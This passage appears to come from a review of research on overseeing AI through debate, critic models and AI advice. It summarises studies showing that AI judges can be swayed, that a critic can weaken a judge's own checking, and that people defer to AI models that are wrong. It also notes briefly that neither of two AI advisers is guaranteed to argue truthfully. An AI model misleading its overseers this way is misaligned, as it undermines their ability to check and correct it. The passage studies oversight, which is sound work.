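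Debate was less dependable when AI models did the judging. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could have been chance. The researchers also set up panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of the judges to start from false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

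Elasky and colleagues may have found why the results vary. They had one AI model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a weaker one judge whether it was correct. The critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. It improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

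In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution less often once it had the critic's opinion. A second adviser can therefore weaken oversight if the overseer relies on its opinion instead of checking. One independent criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In all the debate experiments except Elasky and colleagues', one of the two advisers argued for the truth by design. An overseer who consults two AI models has no guarantee that either will do so, particularly if the same company trained both.

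### How people use AI advice

The acceptance threshold assumes an overseer who is willing to refuse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) suggests that advice itself can weaken that willingness. It reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

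In one experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and those with access 3% of the time. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the average from 30 to 76 out of 100.

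Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. When they repeated this rule before every question, people with access to the AI consulted it less and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without it declined 41% of the time. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

The researchers designed the questions to make the AI fail, so the study does not show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. The payments were also tiny, and somebody approving a national standard would presumably take more care. The participants also didn't have any particular reason to suspect the AI. But NIST's staff did not expect the NSA to mislead them either, and knowing the right threshold does not help an overseer who never considers refusing.

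Another study from the same month found that people made too little use of a good adviser. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely it was that the person was over 21. An AI system then predicted whether the person was over or under 21, and the participants could revise their estimates. The AI was right for 76.3% of the photographs. The participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 66.2% after, so most would have done better by copying it.

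When the AI disagreed with participants, those who had been unsure changed their estimates less than those who had been almost certain. Participants who had leaned slightly against the AI's recommendation shifted their estimates by about 8 percentage points. Bayes' rule suggests about 24 points, given how often the AI was right and assuming that its errors were independent of theirs. Among participants who had been almost certain that a person was under 21, the average estimate of the chance that the person was 21 or older rose from 2.5% to 32%, whereas the same calculation gives about 7%. The larger jump may have been sensible, since people who say they are almost certain are often overconfident.

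The two studies may have reached opposite results because Kovach and colleagues made participants write down an estimate before they saw the advice, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues let them consult the AI before committing to anything. Neither study tested this explanation. An overseer could easily copy the first procedure by recording its own assessment before it hears the informed party's.

Kovach and colleagues also told half of their participants how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. Those participants remembered its accuracy somewhat better, but they revised their estimates in almost the same way as everyone else, and their final answers were no more accurate.
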